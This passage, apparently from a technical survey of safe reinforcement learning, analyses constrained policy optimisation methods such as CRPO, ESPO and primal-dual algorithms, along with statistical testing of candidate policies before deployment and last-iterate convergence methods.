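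The primal-dual method overshoots because its multiplier takes many updates to build up and many more to fall. CRPO has no multiplier and changes direction as soon as an estimate crosses the bound, so its swings in this example are only 0.022 wide. But every policy it admits after reaching the bound exceeds the original limit of 0.3 by 0.032. The primal-dual history has larger but only occasional violations.

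Applying the same admission test to the primal-dual history would remove nearly all its violations, but almost every remaining policy would earn no reward. The share of safe policies in an unfiltered history is therefore a poor predictor of how useful the admitted policies would be.

This calculation is close to a best case for CRPO, since real training has noisy estimates and policy updates with less predictable effects. Gu and colleagues counted CRPO's updates on a task where a simulated humanoid learns to stand up. Of 500 updates, 178 raised the reward and 322 lowered the cost.

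The 36% admission share mentioned earlier comes from these counts, but it is an upper limit. To encourage exploration, Gu and colleagues enforced the safety constraint only after the first 40 epochs, so up to 40 of the 178 reward steps may have followed policies that would have failed the test. If all 40 would have failed, only 138 policies, or 28% of the history, would have passed.

ESPO, which Gu and colleagues designed to reduce oscillation, devoted 99.4% of its updates at least partly to reward. That figure includes 199 updates made when the estimated cost was between 1,400, the limit, and 1,700, where ESPO combined the reward and cost objectives. Above that range, it made three updates for cost alone. At least 40% of its policies therefore had an estimated cost at or above the limit. ESPO still did better than CRPO, which had at least 64% of its policies above its own bound. However,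 much of the difference between ESPO's 99.4% and CRPO's 36% comes from how the two methods classify policies slightly over the limit.

The paper also proves that, with suitably chosen weights, ESPO stays in the acceptable region once it enters it. This region includes the extra allowance of 300, so under this guarantee every later policy can still exceed the original limit by up to 21%.

These counts don't record the order in which the updates occurred. CRPO's 322 cost steps could have formed one long stretch after the unconstrained start, in which case most of the admitted policies would come from a stable later period. They could also have alternated with reward steps throughout training, which would mean that CRPO kept crossing its bound until the end. The counts also come from a single task and have no measure of variation between runs.

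There is even less direct evidence on the random draw. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues reported how often CRPO's randomly drawn policy violated a constraint. An experiment could measure this by saving the admitted set from many training runs, drawing several policies from each set, and estimating each drawn policy's cost with new episodes. This would separate the variation between draws from the variation between training runs.

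### The OmniSafe benchmark

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of a popular software library for safe reinforcement learning, covers 14 tasks and about 20 algorithms, but it does not fill this gap because it omits CRPO. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the primal-dual methods in OmniSafe generally perform better than CRPO, but they did not include CRPO in their own OmniSafe experiments.

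The results still show how often established methods exceed the cost limit after long training. The limit was 25 in every task, and the methods were evaluated after 10 million training steps. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are primal-dual versions of PPO and TRPO. CPPOPID adjusts its Lagrange multiplier with a feedback controller intended to reduce oscillation.

| Method | Speed-limit tasks with mean cost above 25 (of 6) | Navigation tasks with mean cost above 25 (of 8) |
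|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 6 |
| CPPOPID | 0 | 6 |
| CPO | 0 | 8 |

All four methods had far lower costs than unconstrained PPO, whose mean costs ranged from 56 to 960. They usually met the limit when the constraint was on the robot's speed but often exceeded it when the robot had to navigate around hazards. CPO met the limit in all six speed tasks and exceeded it in all eight navigation tasks. But its safe share was more than 99% in the experiment by Mestres and colleagues, so a good result on one navigation problem may not carry over to others.

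Some results can be very poor even when the mean cost is below the limit. In one navigation task, where a simulated car has to reach a goal, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 21.72 with a standard deviation of 32.06. Costs cannot be negative, so at least one evaluation must have had a cost above 60. OmniSafe reports only one standard deviation for each result, so the spread could come from a few unsafe policies or from rare bad episodes under policies that meet the limit on average. The table covers policies at the end of training, not policies drawn from the training history.

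### How estimation errors admit unsafe policies

An algorithm that filters its training history must rely on estimates of whether each policy satisfies the constraints. Errors in those estimates let through some policies that violate the constraints and reject some that satisfy them, but only the first kind of error affects the safety of the draw.

The effect is easy to calculate when true costs and estimation errors follow normal distributions. Suppose that true costs are centred on the admission bound, with a standard deviation of s, and that the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of e. The share of admitted policies whose true cost exceeds the bound is then

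arctan(e/s)/π.

This share is 10% if e is a third of s, 25% if e equals s, and 35% if e is twice s. With exact estimates it would be zero.

CRPO tends to keep its policies near the bound, which makes s small. A large share of the admitted policies is then wrongly admitted, but their costs exceed the bound by little. With a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 1, the bound is 26. If each estimate uses 20 episodes and the standard deviation of cost between episodes is 2, e is about 0.45. If s is also 0.45, a quarter of the admitted policies have true costs above 26, and these exceed it by about 0.2 on average. The excess is larger when costs swing more widely during training. With s = 3 and e = 2, the share is 19%, but the average excess is about 1.1.

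Estimation errors are more dangerous when accidents are rare, because the errors are then far from symmetric. Suppose the limit is one crash per 100 episodes and a policy crashes in 2% of its episodes. In a test of 20 episodes, it has a 67% chance of not crashing at all. Its estimated crash rate would then be zero, and it would enter the admitted set despite crashing at twice the permitted rate.

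The percentages that Mestres and colleagues report are also based on estimates from 100 or 200 episodes per policy, but they cover every policy, not just those that look safe. If the estimation errors are symmetric, an unsafe policy looks safe at most half the time, so the true share of unsafe policies should be no more than about twice the measured share. For RL-SGF with free movement, that would be 0.08% instead of 0.04%. If collisions are rare, the errors are skewed and the true share could be higher than that.

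With 10 episodes per estimate, fewer than 0.4% of the RL-SGF policies appeared unsafe, and with 400 none did. More episodes improved both the training and the measurement, so this comparison does not separate the two effects.

### Plots that reveal unsafe policies

The usual plot in this field shows the average cost over several seeds, which can hide even extreme oscillation. Suppose eight runs switch independently between a cost of 0 and a cost of 1, with a limit of 1/2. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.18, so the plotted curve stays fairly close to the limit, although no policy has a cost near it. Smoothing each run over ten independent checkpoints (saved policies) before averaging would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.06.

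The shaded band around such a curve shows uncertainty about the mean, not the range of policies that a draw could return. Moskovitz and colleagues show one standard error, and Mestres and colleagues show a 95% confidence interval. Both narrow as the number of seeds grows, but the range of policies does not.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* plots one seed for each method of data collection because averaging can mask fluctuations. But a single run could look fairly calm or very unstable, depending on the seed. With one new episode per update, a quarter of the ordinary primal-dual runs had a late spread below 0.08 and another quarter had one above 0.31. Plotting a thin line for every seed would show both the calm and the unstable runs.

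For a random draw, the most informative number is the share of stored policies that violate the limit. This share is best reported separately for each run, because an average of 20% could mean that every run has some unsafe policies or that one run in five has only unsafe ones. Reporting it for both the original limit and the limit plus the tolerance would distinguish the small violations that CRPO permits from failures of its test. The share for the last part of training would show whether the violations stopped.

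The worst stored policy shows how much harm an unlucky draw could do, but the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If 200 policies all have a true cost of 25 and the estimates have a standard error of 2, the highest estimate will be about 30.5 on average. The policy with the highest estimate therefore needs a new estimate from fresh episodes before anyone concludes that it is unsafe.

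Recording policies at regular intervals can hide every violation. If training alternates between a safe and an unsafe policy, saving every tenth policy records either only safe policies or only unsafe ones, although half of the policies in the history are safe. Recording at random times avoids this.

None of these plots shows which policies are safe but earn little reward. For an algorithm like CRPO, a scatter plot of every admitted policy's cost against its reward would show both these policies and those just over the cost limit.

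## Testing and selecting a policy before it is deployed

The policies admitted to the draw can include some that exceed the cost limit and some that earn very little reward. A designer can screen out most of these by drawing several policies, testing each on new episodes and deploying the best one that passes. This bounds the deployed policy's own cost, not just the average cost over the draw. The test takes many episodes, especially for policies whose cost is close to the limit, and these often have the highest rewards.

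### The test and its margin

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the number of candidates k, the number of test episodes n and the permitted failure probability δ, then draw k policies from the admitted set.
2. Run each candidate for n new episodes without updating it, and record the total reward and cost of every episode.
3. Add a margin to each candidate's average cost to get an upper confidence bound on its expected cost.
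4. Reject every candidate whose upper bound exceeds the limit.
5. Deploy the remaining candidate with the highest average reward. If none remains, deploy none of them.

Hoeffding's inequality supplies the margin when the cost of an episode has a known range. In its one-sided form, which *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses in a proof, the chance that the average of n independent episodes is too low by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²/M²), where M is the width of the range. Setting this equal to δ/k gives

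margin = M √(ln(k/δ) / (2n)).

If each candidate's bound is wrong with probability at most δ/k, the probability that any of the k bounds is wrong is at most δ. This probability is over the test episodes, and the guarantee holds whichever policies were drawn. The table gives the margins for episode costs between 0 and 100 and δ = 0.05.

| Candidates | Episodes per candidate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
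| 1 | 1,000 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 14,979 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5.15 |
| 10 | 26,492 | 1.00 |

Extra candidates widen the margin only slowly, because k appears inside a logarithm. Halving the margin, however, takes four times as many episodes.

The test can reject policies that meet the limit. Suppose a designer tests the six admitted policies from the ten-policy example for 1,000 episodes each, with the limit at 25. The margin is 4.89, so a policy needs an average cost of at most 20.11 to pass. Only policies 4 and 7 are likely to pass, and the designer would deploy policy 4, which has a reward of 35. Policy 1 has a reward of 60 and a true cost of 24, but it would need about 96,000 episodes to pass reliably. Policy 9 has a true cost of exactly 25, which meets the limit, but it would fail more than 99% of the time no matter how many episodes the test used.

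Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable costs possible within the range. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that such strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, the normal margin for ten candidates and 1,000 episodes is about 1.6 instead of 5.15. But the approximation can fail badly when accidents are rare. If none happens during the test, the estimated standard deviation and the margin are both zero.

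When each episode either fails or succeeds, the Clopper–Pearson bound avoids both problems by using the exact binomial distribution. A policy that completes 299 episodes without a crash has a crash rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require 14,979 crash-free episodes for the same conclusion.

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound to decide whether a policy is ready for deployment. A policy passes only if the 90% upper bound on its failure probability is at most 0.05, which requires at least 45 episodes even if none fails. The combined score covers task performance and safety. In one simulated driving environment, a policy trained with PPO passed when judged only on task performance but failed when judged only on safety.

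### Why the test needs new episodes

Training already provides estimates of every stored policy's reward and cost. Choosing the policy with the best estimates favours luck as well as quality, because a policy can have good estimates just because its episodes happened to go well.

Suppose the true rewards of 100 admitted policies are normally distributed around 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and the estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The policy with the highest estimate will have an estimated reward of about 77.7 on average, but a true reward of only about 68.9. Choosing this policy is still much better than drawing one at random, but its estimate is too high to use as a forecast of its reward.

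This bias in the cost estimates affects safety because the admission test favours policies whose costs are underestimated. A confidence bound calculated from the same episodes would not account for this selection. Errors in estimates from new episodes do not depend on how the designer chose the candidates.

Testing several candidates raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. If ten unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, which is why the margin uses δ/k. Repeated rounds need a similar correction. A designer who may draw more candidates after a failed round could allow a δ/2 chance of passing an unsafe policy in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, which keeps the total chance at or below δ. Extending a candidate's test only because it narrowly failed also gives it another chance to pass by luck.

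All k cost bounds hold at the same time, so choosing the candidate with the highest reward does not invalidate its cost bound. Its measured reward will still be too high on average, so an accurate estimate requires new episodes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects one checkpoint from each training run using ten episodes per evaluation, then evaluates that checkpoint on 1,000 new episodes. The second evaluation makes the reported results more trustworthy, but ten episodes are far too few for a safety test, because the Hoeffding margin for costs between 0 and 100 would be nearly 39.

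Seldonian algorithms, which return a solution only if it passes a safety test, also use separate data for choosing the solution and testing it. The version in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) chooses a candidate language model using one dataset and calculates an upper bound on its harmfulness from another. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

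### From an average guarantee to a reliable choice

Testing helps only if at least one candidate is good. Ghadimi and Lan showed how a few independent training runs can make this very likely. Let β be their bound on the expected squared gradient at the output of one run. By Markov's inequality, each output has a squared gradient above 2β with probability at most 1/2, so all S outputs do with probability at most 2^(−S). Their second phase, described earlier, selects one of these outputs using T new samples for each. For any λ > 0, its squared gradient is below

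8β + 6λσ²/T

except with probability at most (S + 1)/λ + 2^(−S). The σ²/T term accounts for errors in the second phase, which can make a poor output look best.

To reduce the failure probability from 5% to 1%, the scheme needs eight runs instead of six, whereas a single run would need 25 times as many updates when noise dominates the error. However, the proof requires β to be a sixteenth of the target, so each of the scheme's runs takes 256 times as many updates as a run with β equal to the target. At a 5% failure probability, the scheme's six runs together take 1,536 times as many updates as that baseline, compared with 400 times for a single run that relies on Markov's inequality. At 1%, the scheme takes 2,048 times as many and the single run 10,000 times. Leaving aside the samples for the second phase, the scheme is therefore worthwhile only when the permitted failure probability is small.

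In a constrained problem, a candidate policy must be good on both reward and cost. Separate bounds on reward and cost don't guarantee this, because every draw from the bandit history of 300 and 700 policies is good on one and poor on the other. If a single draw is acceptable on both with probability q, the probability that none of k independent draws is acceptable on both is (1 − q)^k.

CRPO's admission test helps determine q. When the training estimates are accurate, every admitted policy is within η + e of each limit, so only the reward can be poor. In the earlier example, where the best safe policy earned 8, the bound for a single draw allowed a 50% chance of losing 2 or more and a 30% chance of losing 4 or more. At those rates, the chance that all five draws lose at least 2 is about 3%, and the chance that all five lose at least 4 is about 0.25%.

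These five draws can come from a single CRPO run, because CRPO's theorem bounds the average over draws from the particular history that training produced. Ghadimi and Lan's expectation also averages over the noise in training, so their argument requires independent runs. Drawing repeatedly from one history takes almost no computation, but it cannot help if training has failed, and guarding against that requires training more than once.

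### Training against a tighter limit

A candidate can be good by CRPO's standard and still fail the test, because it may exceed the original limit by up to η + e. To pass reliably, its true cost must be below the limit by twice the test margin. The test average may be too high by one margin, and the upper bound adds another. The designer can allow for this by training against d − ε, with

ε = η + e + 2 × margin.

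With a tolerance of 1, a training error of at most 0.5 and a test margin of 1, ε is 3.5, so a limit of 25 becomes 21.5 in training. With ten candidates and 1,000 episodes, the test margin is 5.15 and the training limit would be 13.2. More test episodes reduce the margin and so allow a higher training limit.

The cost in reward depends on how much room there is below the limit. Suppose some policy π_s has a cost ξ below it. A mixture that runs π_s in a share ε/ξ of episodes and the best safe policy π* in the rest meets the tighter limit. Compared with π*, it loses

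(ε/ξ) · (J_0(π*) − J_0(π_s)).

Some single policy has the same expected totals, so the best policy under the tighter limit loses no more than this. If π* earns 8 and π_s earns 4 with ξ = 2, tightening the limit by 0.5 reduces the reward by at most 1. With ξ = 0.6, that bound rises to about 3.3. If ε is larger than the greatest margin any policy can achieve, no policy meets the tighter limit.

Vaswani and colleagues tighten the constraint limit so that the resulting mixture does not violate the original constraint. To keep the reward loss below ε, they tighten the limit by only ε(1 − γ)ζ/20, where ζ is the greatest achievable margin. With ε = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, this is 0.0025. The cost estimates must be accurate to within an even smaller amount, which is why strict feasibility raised the requirement from 400,000 to 40 million samples in the earlier example. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity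 Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens limits on long-run averages by εζ/32, which also shrinks as the margin does.

Vaswani and colleagues' guarantee covers only the mixture of policies. Tightening the constraint protects a single randomly drawn policy only if, as in CRPO, every policy must pass a test that bounds its cost before it can be drawn.

### Spending test episodes where they matter

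Testing every candidate policy for the same number of episodes wastes episodes when some are clearly worse. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) studies how to find the best option that meets a set of limits with as few measurements as possible. Its main example is a search for the most potent drug among those that are safe and soluble, where each property needs its own experiment.

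A drug can be eliminated because it is unsafe or because a safe alternative is more potent, and their algorithm uses whichever reason is easier to establish. The number of measurements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, either between the two drugs' potencies or between a drug's toxicity and the safety limit. In the ten-policy example, policy 4's reward is 25 lower than policy 1's, while policy 1's cost is only 1 below the limit. If rewards and costs are equally variable, eliminating policy 4 on reward takes about 1/625 as many episodes as establishing that policy 1 is safe.

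Most of the effort therefore goes to policies near the limit. Cai and Kandasamy prove a lower bound on the expected number of measurements, and their algorithm matches its growth as δ approaches zero. The algorithm can also conclude that no option meets the limits. Testing reward and cost separately usually saves less in reinforcement learning, because each episode reveals both. Separate tests make more sense if measuring the cost requires an extra step, such as dismantling a robot to inspect its joints.

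When the number of test episodes is fixed, the designer must instead make the best choice possible with those episodes. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) develops a method for this case, assuming the expected cost is a linear function of each option's known features.

### Reducing a mixture to a few policies

A designer who chooses a mixture needs to keep it small. Cai and colleagues do this during training. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, instead reduce a finished history. They work with classifiers, but their method also applies to policies whose rewards and costs are known. It chooses weights p_1, …, p_T to

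maximise Σ_t p_t J_0(π_t) subject to Σ_t p_t J_i(π_t) ≤ d_i for every i,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. This is a linear program with T variables. At any corner of its feasible region, at least T conditions hold with equality, and all but m + 1 of the conditions have the form p_t ≥ 0, where m is the number of constraints. An optimal corner therefore uses at most m + 1 policies. With one cost limit, two policies are enough.

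Cotter and colleagues tested this on a classifier that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each of four demographic groups, the rate at which it recognised high earners had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. In the version that enforced these exact rates, the linear program reduced 100 stored classifiers to three and lowered the test error from 14.4% to 14.2%. The reduced mixture met every constraint on the training data, but on the test data the rate for women was only 94.4% of the overall rate, and the rate for Black people was 94.9%.

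*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) reports that reduced mixtures consistently had lower error and smaller constraint violations on training data than uniform ones. This is probably because uniform mixtures include poor models from early training and periods of oscillation. To reduce the gap between training and test results, *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) evaluates the constraints on separate validation data. But selection then favours models that happened to do well on the validation data, so the final mixture still needs a separate test.

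The reduction can also make a drawn policy less likely to be safe. In the ten-policy example, applying the program to the admitted set gives a mixture that uses policy 3 in 95.2% of episodes and policy 7 in the rest. The mean cost is exactly 25 and the mean reward rises from 55.3 to 68.1, but policy 3 exceeds the limit. Drawing one policy with these weights and keeping it would therefore return an unsafe policy about 95% of the time. Policy 9 meets the limit on its own with a reward of 66, so a designer who needs every policy to be safe can use it and lose about 2 units of reward.

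In small problems, the mixture can be turned into a single policy. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2024) uses the fact that, with N constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most N combinations of state and time step. Its algorithm finds where randomisation is necessary, learns weights for a few deterministic policies and recovers a single policy from the occupancy measure of their weighted mixture. It trains against slightly tightened constraints, so with high probability the resulting policy violates no constraints, provided that the problem meets a separation condition. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds one policy from an averaged occupancy measure. With high probability, every policy its algorithm runs is safe, so the average does not rely on safe policies offsetting unsafe ones.

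### When test episodes are dangerous

Running an unsafe candidate for 1,000 episodes could cause the very harm that the limit is meant to prevent. If no accurate simulator exists, a designer can use off-policy evaluation, which estimates a candidate's cost from episodes that another policy has already produced. The standard correction is importance sampling. It multiplies the cost of each recorded episode by

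Π_t π′(a_t | s_t) / π(a_t | s_t),

where π produced the data and π′ is the candidate. Episodes that the candidate would produce more often thus count for more. The resulting average is unbiased if π sometimes takes every action that π′ might take.

Thomas and colleagues developed confidence bounds for such estimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes these bounds as specialised for the estimates' high variance and wide range. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) reports that Thomas and colleagues applied them to digital marketing, guaranteeing with probability at least 1 − δ that a new policy's expected return would reach a user-chosen level.

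Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar test for costs. They split the recorded data into two parts, improve a candidate with one and calculate an upper bound on each of its costs with the other. They divide δ equally among the constraints. The candidate replaces the current policy only if every bound is below its threshold. On a pole-balancing task, an ordinary method's costs swung severely when the learning rate was too high, while their method's costs fell steadily. When the learning rate was well chosen, their method learned more slowly than the ordinary one.

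The proof assumes that the safety test is run once, but in the pseudocode the algorithm can keep updating a rejected candidate and testing it again on the same data. To be sure that the stated guarantee holds, the algorithm would have to divide δ by the maximum number of attempts as well. The bound also assumes that the average of the weighted costs is approximately normal, which may be false if a few episodes have very large weights.

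Long episodes make such weights likely. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate takes the first with probability 0.6. The mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, reaching about 2.2 after 20 steps and about 2,500 after 200. With 200-step episodes, 100,000 recorded episodes would be about as informative as 40 direct tests of the candidate. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports that the bounds of Thomas and colleagues stayed near zero in its experiment and notes that a tight bound can require ten million episodes. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) uses learned models of the environment to obtain bounds from less data, but these bounds are only approximate.

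Another approach is to choose which candidates to run. *RACE* (2026) ranks robot policies by comparing their predictions with recordings of successful episodes. It can produce a shortlist without running any of the policies, but the ranking does not bound a policy's cost. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) keeps the tests themselves safe by assuming that reward and risk follow a linear or monotonic pattern. This assumption suits drug doses, where a low dose provides evidence about a slightly higher one, but policies in a training history seldom have such a simple order.

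### What testing cannot fix

As in the monitoring problem, a history may contain no safe policy, but repeated failures do not prove this. If ten random draws are all unacceptable, up to 26% of the admitted set could still be acceptable at 95% confidence. If testing more draws does not help, the designer has to retrain, relax the limit or, where the limit allows it, use a mixture.

Even a valid test gives weak assurance when safe candidates are rare. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes Seldonian guarantees as holding with probability at least 1 − δ. This limits how often the whole procedure deploys an unsafe policy, not the share of approved policies that are unsafe. Suppose 1% of candidates are safe and always pass the test, while each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing. Then about 83% of the policies that pass are unsafe. Better training or a much smaller δ would reduce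 this share.

The test also covers only the conditions under which the episodes ran. If a simulator understates the expected cost by 3, the true expected cost can exceed the upper bound by up to 3, and more simulated episodes will not correct this. CORE-RL therefore also tests policies under perturbed conditions.

Testing in many environments is better than running many episodes in one. If a delivery robot is unsafe in 5% of buildings, a test in one randomly chosen building will miss the problem 95% of the time, however long the test lasts. With 59 randomly chosen buildings, the chance of including at least one where the robot is unsafe reaches 95%. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) applies this idea in training. It samples many simulated environments to find a policy that is safe across the distribution they come from. For δ = 0.05, its algorithm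 starts with about 3,600 environments. Its guarantee would not cover a building with wet floors if the distribution included only buildings with dry floors.

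## Training methods that do not need a random draw

A random draw is unnecessary if training is designed to make the last policy close to the best constrained policy, or to keep every policy within the limits throughout training. The known guarantees for a last policy usually require more training than those for a mixture, and keeping every policy within the limits usually requires a safe policy to start from.

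### Regularising the policy and the multipliers

An ordinary primal-dual step runs at right angles to the direction of the solution, so it never gets closer. Ding and colleagues add a weak pull to both variables by extending the Lagrangian with the term

τ (H(π) + ½ Σ_i λ_i²).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s), which is larger for more random policies. The parameter τ sets the strength of the pull. Maximising over policies now favours random ones, and minimising over multipliers favours small ones. In the version that Müller and colleagues use, the updates with step size α are

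π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(α Q_τ(s, a)),

λ_i ← (1 − ατ) λ_i + α (J_i(π_k) − d_i),

followed by the usual cap on the multipliers. Q_τ is the action value for the combined reward plus a bonus of −τ log π_k(a|s), which is largest for actions that the policy rarely takes.

In the two-action bandit with a limit of 0.3, let p be the probability of the first action and let z = log(p/(1 − p)). The updates become

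z ← z + α(1 − λ − τz),  λ ← λ + α(p − 0.3 − τλ).

With very small steps and τ = 0, z and λ circle forever. With τ = 0.1, their swings near the solution shrink by about 72% per cycle, and with τ = 0.01, by about 13%.

The pull also moves the solution. At τ = 0.1 the updates settle at p = 0.404, about a third over the limit, and at τ = 0.01 they settle at p = 0.310. Lowering τ therefore makes the solution more accurate but slows the damping. It also requires a smaller step size. At τ = 0.01, the updates still spiral outwards if the step size is larger than about 0.093.

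The general proof has the same trade-off. Let Φ_k measure the distance from the regularised solution, as a KL divergence for the policy plus half the squared distance for the multipliers. Then, for some constant C,

Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ατ)^k Φ_1 + Cα/τ.

The first term becomes negligible after somewhat more than 1/(ατ) updates, and the second is small only if α is much smaller than τ. Errors in reward and cost grow as √Φ, so keeping them near ε requires Φ to be about ε². Ding and colleagues set τ in proportion to ε² and α in proportion to ε⁴, so their method needs about ε^(−6) updates.

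Their analysis covers a single constraint and keeps every action's probability above a small floor, which requires solving a small convex problem at each update. Müller and colleagues removed the floor and allowed several constraints. To bound each violation separately, they let the cap on the multipliers grow as 1/ε. Larger multipliers require smaller steps, which raises the bound to ε^(−10).

The theoretical settings are very cautious. Müller and colleagues' theorem sets τ to K^(−1/7) when the agent learns from K episodes, so τ reaches 0.1 only after ten million episodes. In their experiments, they chose the settings by trial, and the method did better than the theory predicts.

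### Optimistic gradients

ReLOAD, the method that Moskovitz and colleagues propose, leaves the Lagrangian alone and changes the gradient. If g_k is the gradient at update k, both the policy and the multipliers use

2g_k − g_{k−1}

in its place. This adds the latest change in the gradient, as a guess at the next one.

On the function xy, 100 optimistic steps of size 0.1 reduce the players' distance from the solution from 1 to about 0.61, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.006. After 100 ordinary steps, the distance grows to 1.64, because an ordinary step of size α multiplies it by about 1 + α²/2. The gradient turns as the players move around the solution. An optimistic step includes this change, which adds an inward movement of about α² times the distance, so each step multiplies the distance by about 1 − α²/2.

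Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multipliers optimistic can fail, because the policy and the multipliers may still cycle instead of converging. The reinforcement learning algorithm may therefore need to change too, which is less convenient.

They also prove that the last iterate converges when both players are optimistic, but they give no general rate for CMDPs. Their theorem that does give a rate requires curvature that the ordinary Lagrangian lacks, because the Lagrangian is linear in both the occupancy measure and the multipliers. Müller and colleagues object that the proof applies to a hypothetical algorithm whose updates nobody can compute efficiently.

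Ding and colleagues developed an optimistic method that works directly on policies. Each update first takes a trial step using the previous gradient, then returns to the original point and takes the real step using the gradient at the trial point. The number of updates grows as log²(1/ε), which is slower than any power of 1/ε. The theorem assumes that every state can be a starting state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often.

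The constant in this bound can be very large. Suppose there are 25 equally likely starting states and four actions, with γ = 0.9, and some policy satisfies the constraint with a slack of 1. Even with an unspecified constant in the theorem set to 1, the guaranteed reduction in squared distance is at most one part in 10²² per update. The theorem also limits the step size to 0.0000625 here. In their experiment, Ding and colleagues used a step size of 0.1, and the optimistic method hardly oscillated and earned the highest reward of the four methods compared. The method may therefore work well in practice, but the theorem does not help in deciding how long to train.

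### Augmented Lagrangians

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add a penalty on the square of the violation. In terms of costs, their objective is

L_β(π, λ) = J_0(π) − (β/2) Σ_i [max(J_i(π) − d_i + λ_i/β, 0)² − λ_i²/β²],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Each round finds a policy that nearly maximises this objective and then updates the multipliers:

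λ_i ← λ_i + (β/2) max(J_i(π) − d_i, −λ_i/β).

A multiplier can lose at most half its value in one round, however far the cost falls below the limit. This prevents sudden drops in the multiplier that would lead to another violation.

With the penalty, the bandit policy also no longer jumps between extremes as λ passes 1. When λ is near 1, the best policy takes the first action with probability 0.3 + (1 − λ)/β. If β = 10 and λ starts at 0, this probability is 0.4, 0.35, 0.325 and so on in successive rounds. The excess over 0.3 halves each round, and the policy never cycles.

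In general, reaching an error of ε takes about ε^(−2) rounds, but each round requires solving a separate optimisation problem. When the policy is a table, the total is about ε^(−6) gradient evaluations. A larger β enforces the limits more strongly but makes each problem harder to solve.

The gradient of L_β is an ordinary reinforcement learning gradient with a penalty weight of max(λ_i + β(J_i(π) − d_i), 0) on cost i, so standard algorithms such as PPO can solve the problem in each round. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, this weight rises as soon as the cost does. On simulated continuous control tasks, the method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The convergence theorems do not cover the neural networks used in those tests.

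### Regularised dual descent

In their October 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues use entropy to make the multipliers determine the policy, which the right multiplier alone does not do in the ordinary bandit. With an entropy term of strength τ, the only best policy has

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)).

If τ = 0.01, a multiplier of about 1.0085 gives exactly p = 0.3. The remaining task, finding the multipliers, is a smooth convex problem.

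The algorithm improves the policy for the current multipliers and then takes a gradient step on them:

λ_i ← (1 − αμ) λ_i + α (J_i(π) − d_i),

where μ is a second, weak pull. After the last round it fixes the multipliers and computes a policy for them afresh, which takes only about log(1/ε) further updates. The policy it returns is therefore not the one that was current when the multipliers stopped changing.

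The nested version nearly solves the policy problem before every multiplier step and needs about ε^(−2) gradient evaluations. The single-loop version makes only one policy update per multiplier step. This can work because a small change in the multipliers barely changes the best policy, so one update can keep the current policy close to it. The bound for this version is ε^(−5).

A good initial policy improves the bound to ε^(−3.5). Suppose x is the largest gap in log action probabilities between the current policy and the best one for the new multipliers. When γ = 0.9, one policy update reduces this gap to at most 9x², so a gap of 0.01 shrinks to at most 0.0009. The squaring helps only if the gap is already small, so the first policy has to be accurate.

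With K policy updates per multiplier step, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K. It is 3.5 with one update, 2.75 with two and about 2.4 with three, so a few extra updates give most of the benefit of the nested version.

Lu and colleagues compared their single-loop method with five earlier last-iterate methods, including ReLOAD, on a small tabular problem, tuning each one by grid search. Their method was the fastest to bring both the reward gap and the constraint violation near zero, and it did not oscillate. They have not yet tested it on large control tasks.

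### What the rates count

The following table compares the bounds at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last-iterate rates come from the October paper by Lu and colleagues, and the mixture's rate follows from the 1/√K bounds for primal-dual methods.

| Method | Rate | Evaluations at ε = 0.1 | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised, closed-form updates (2024) | ε^(−10) | 10 billion | Several |
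| Regularised, with a probability floor (2023) | ε^(−6) | 1 million | One |
| Augmented Lagrangian (May 2026) | ε^(−6) | 1 million | Several |
| Single-loop dual descent (October 2026) | ε^(−5) | 100,000 | Several |
| The same with a good initial policy | ε^(−3.5) | About 3,200 | Several |
| Nested dual descent (October 2026) | ε^(−2) | 100 | Several |
| Mixture from an ordinary primal-dual method | ε^(−2) | 100 | Several |

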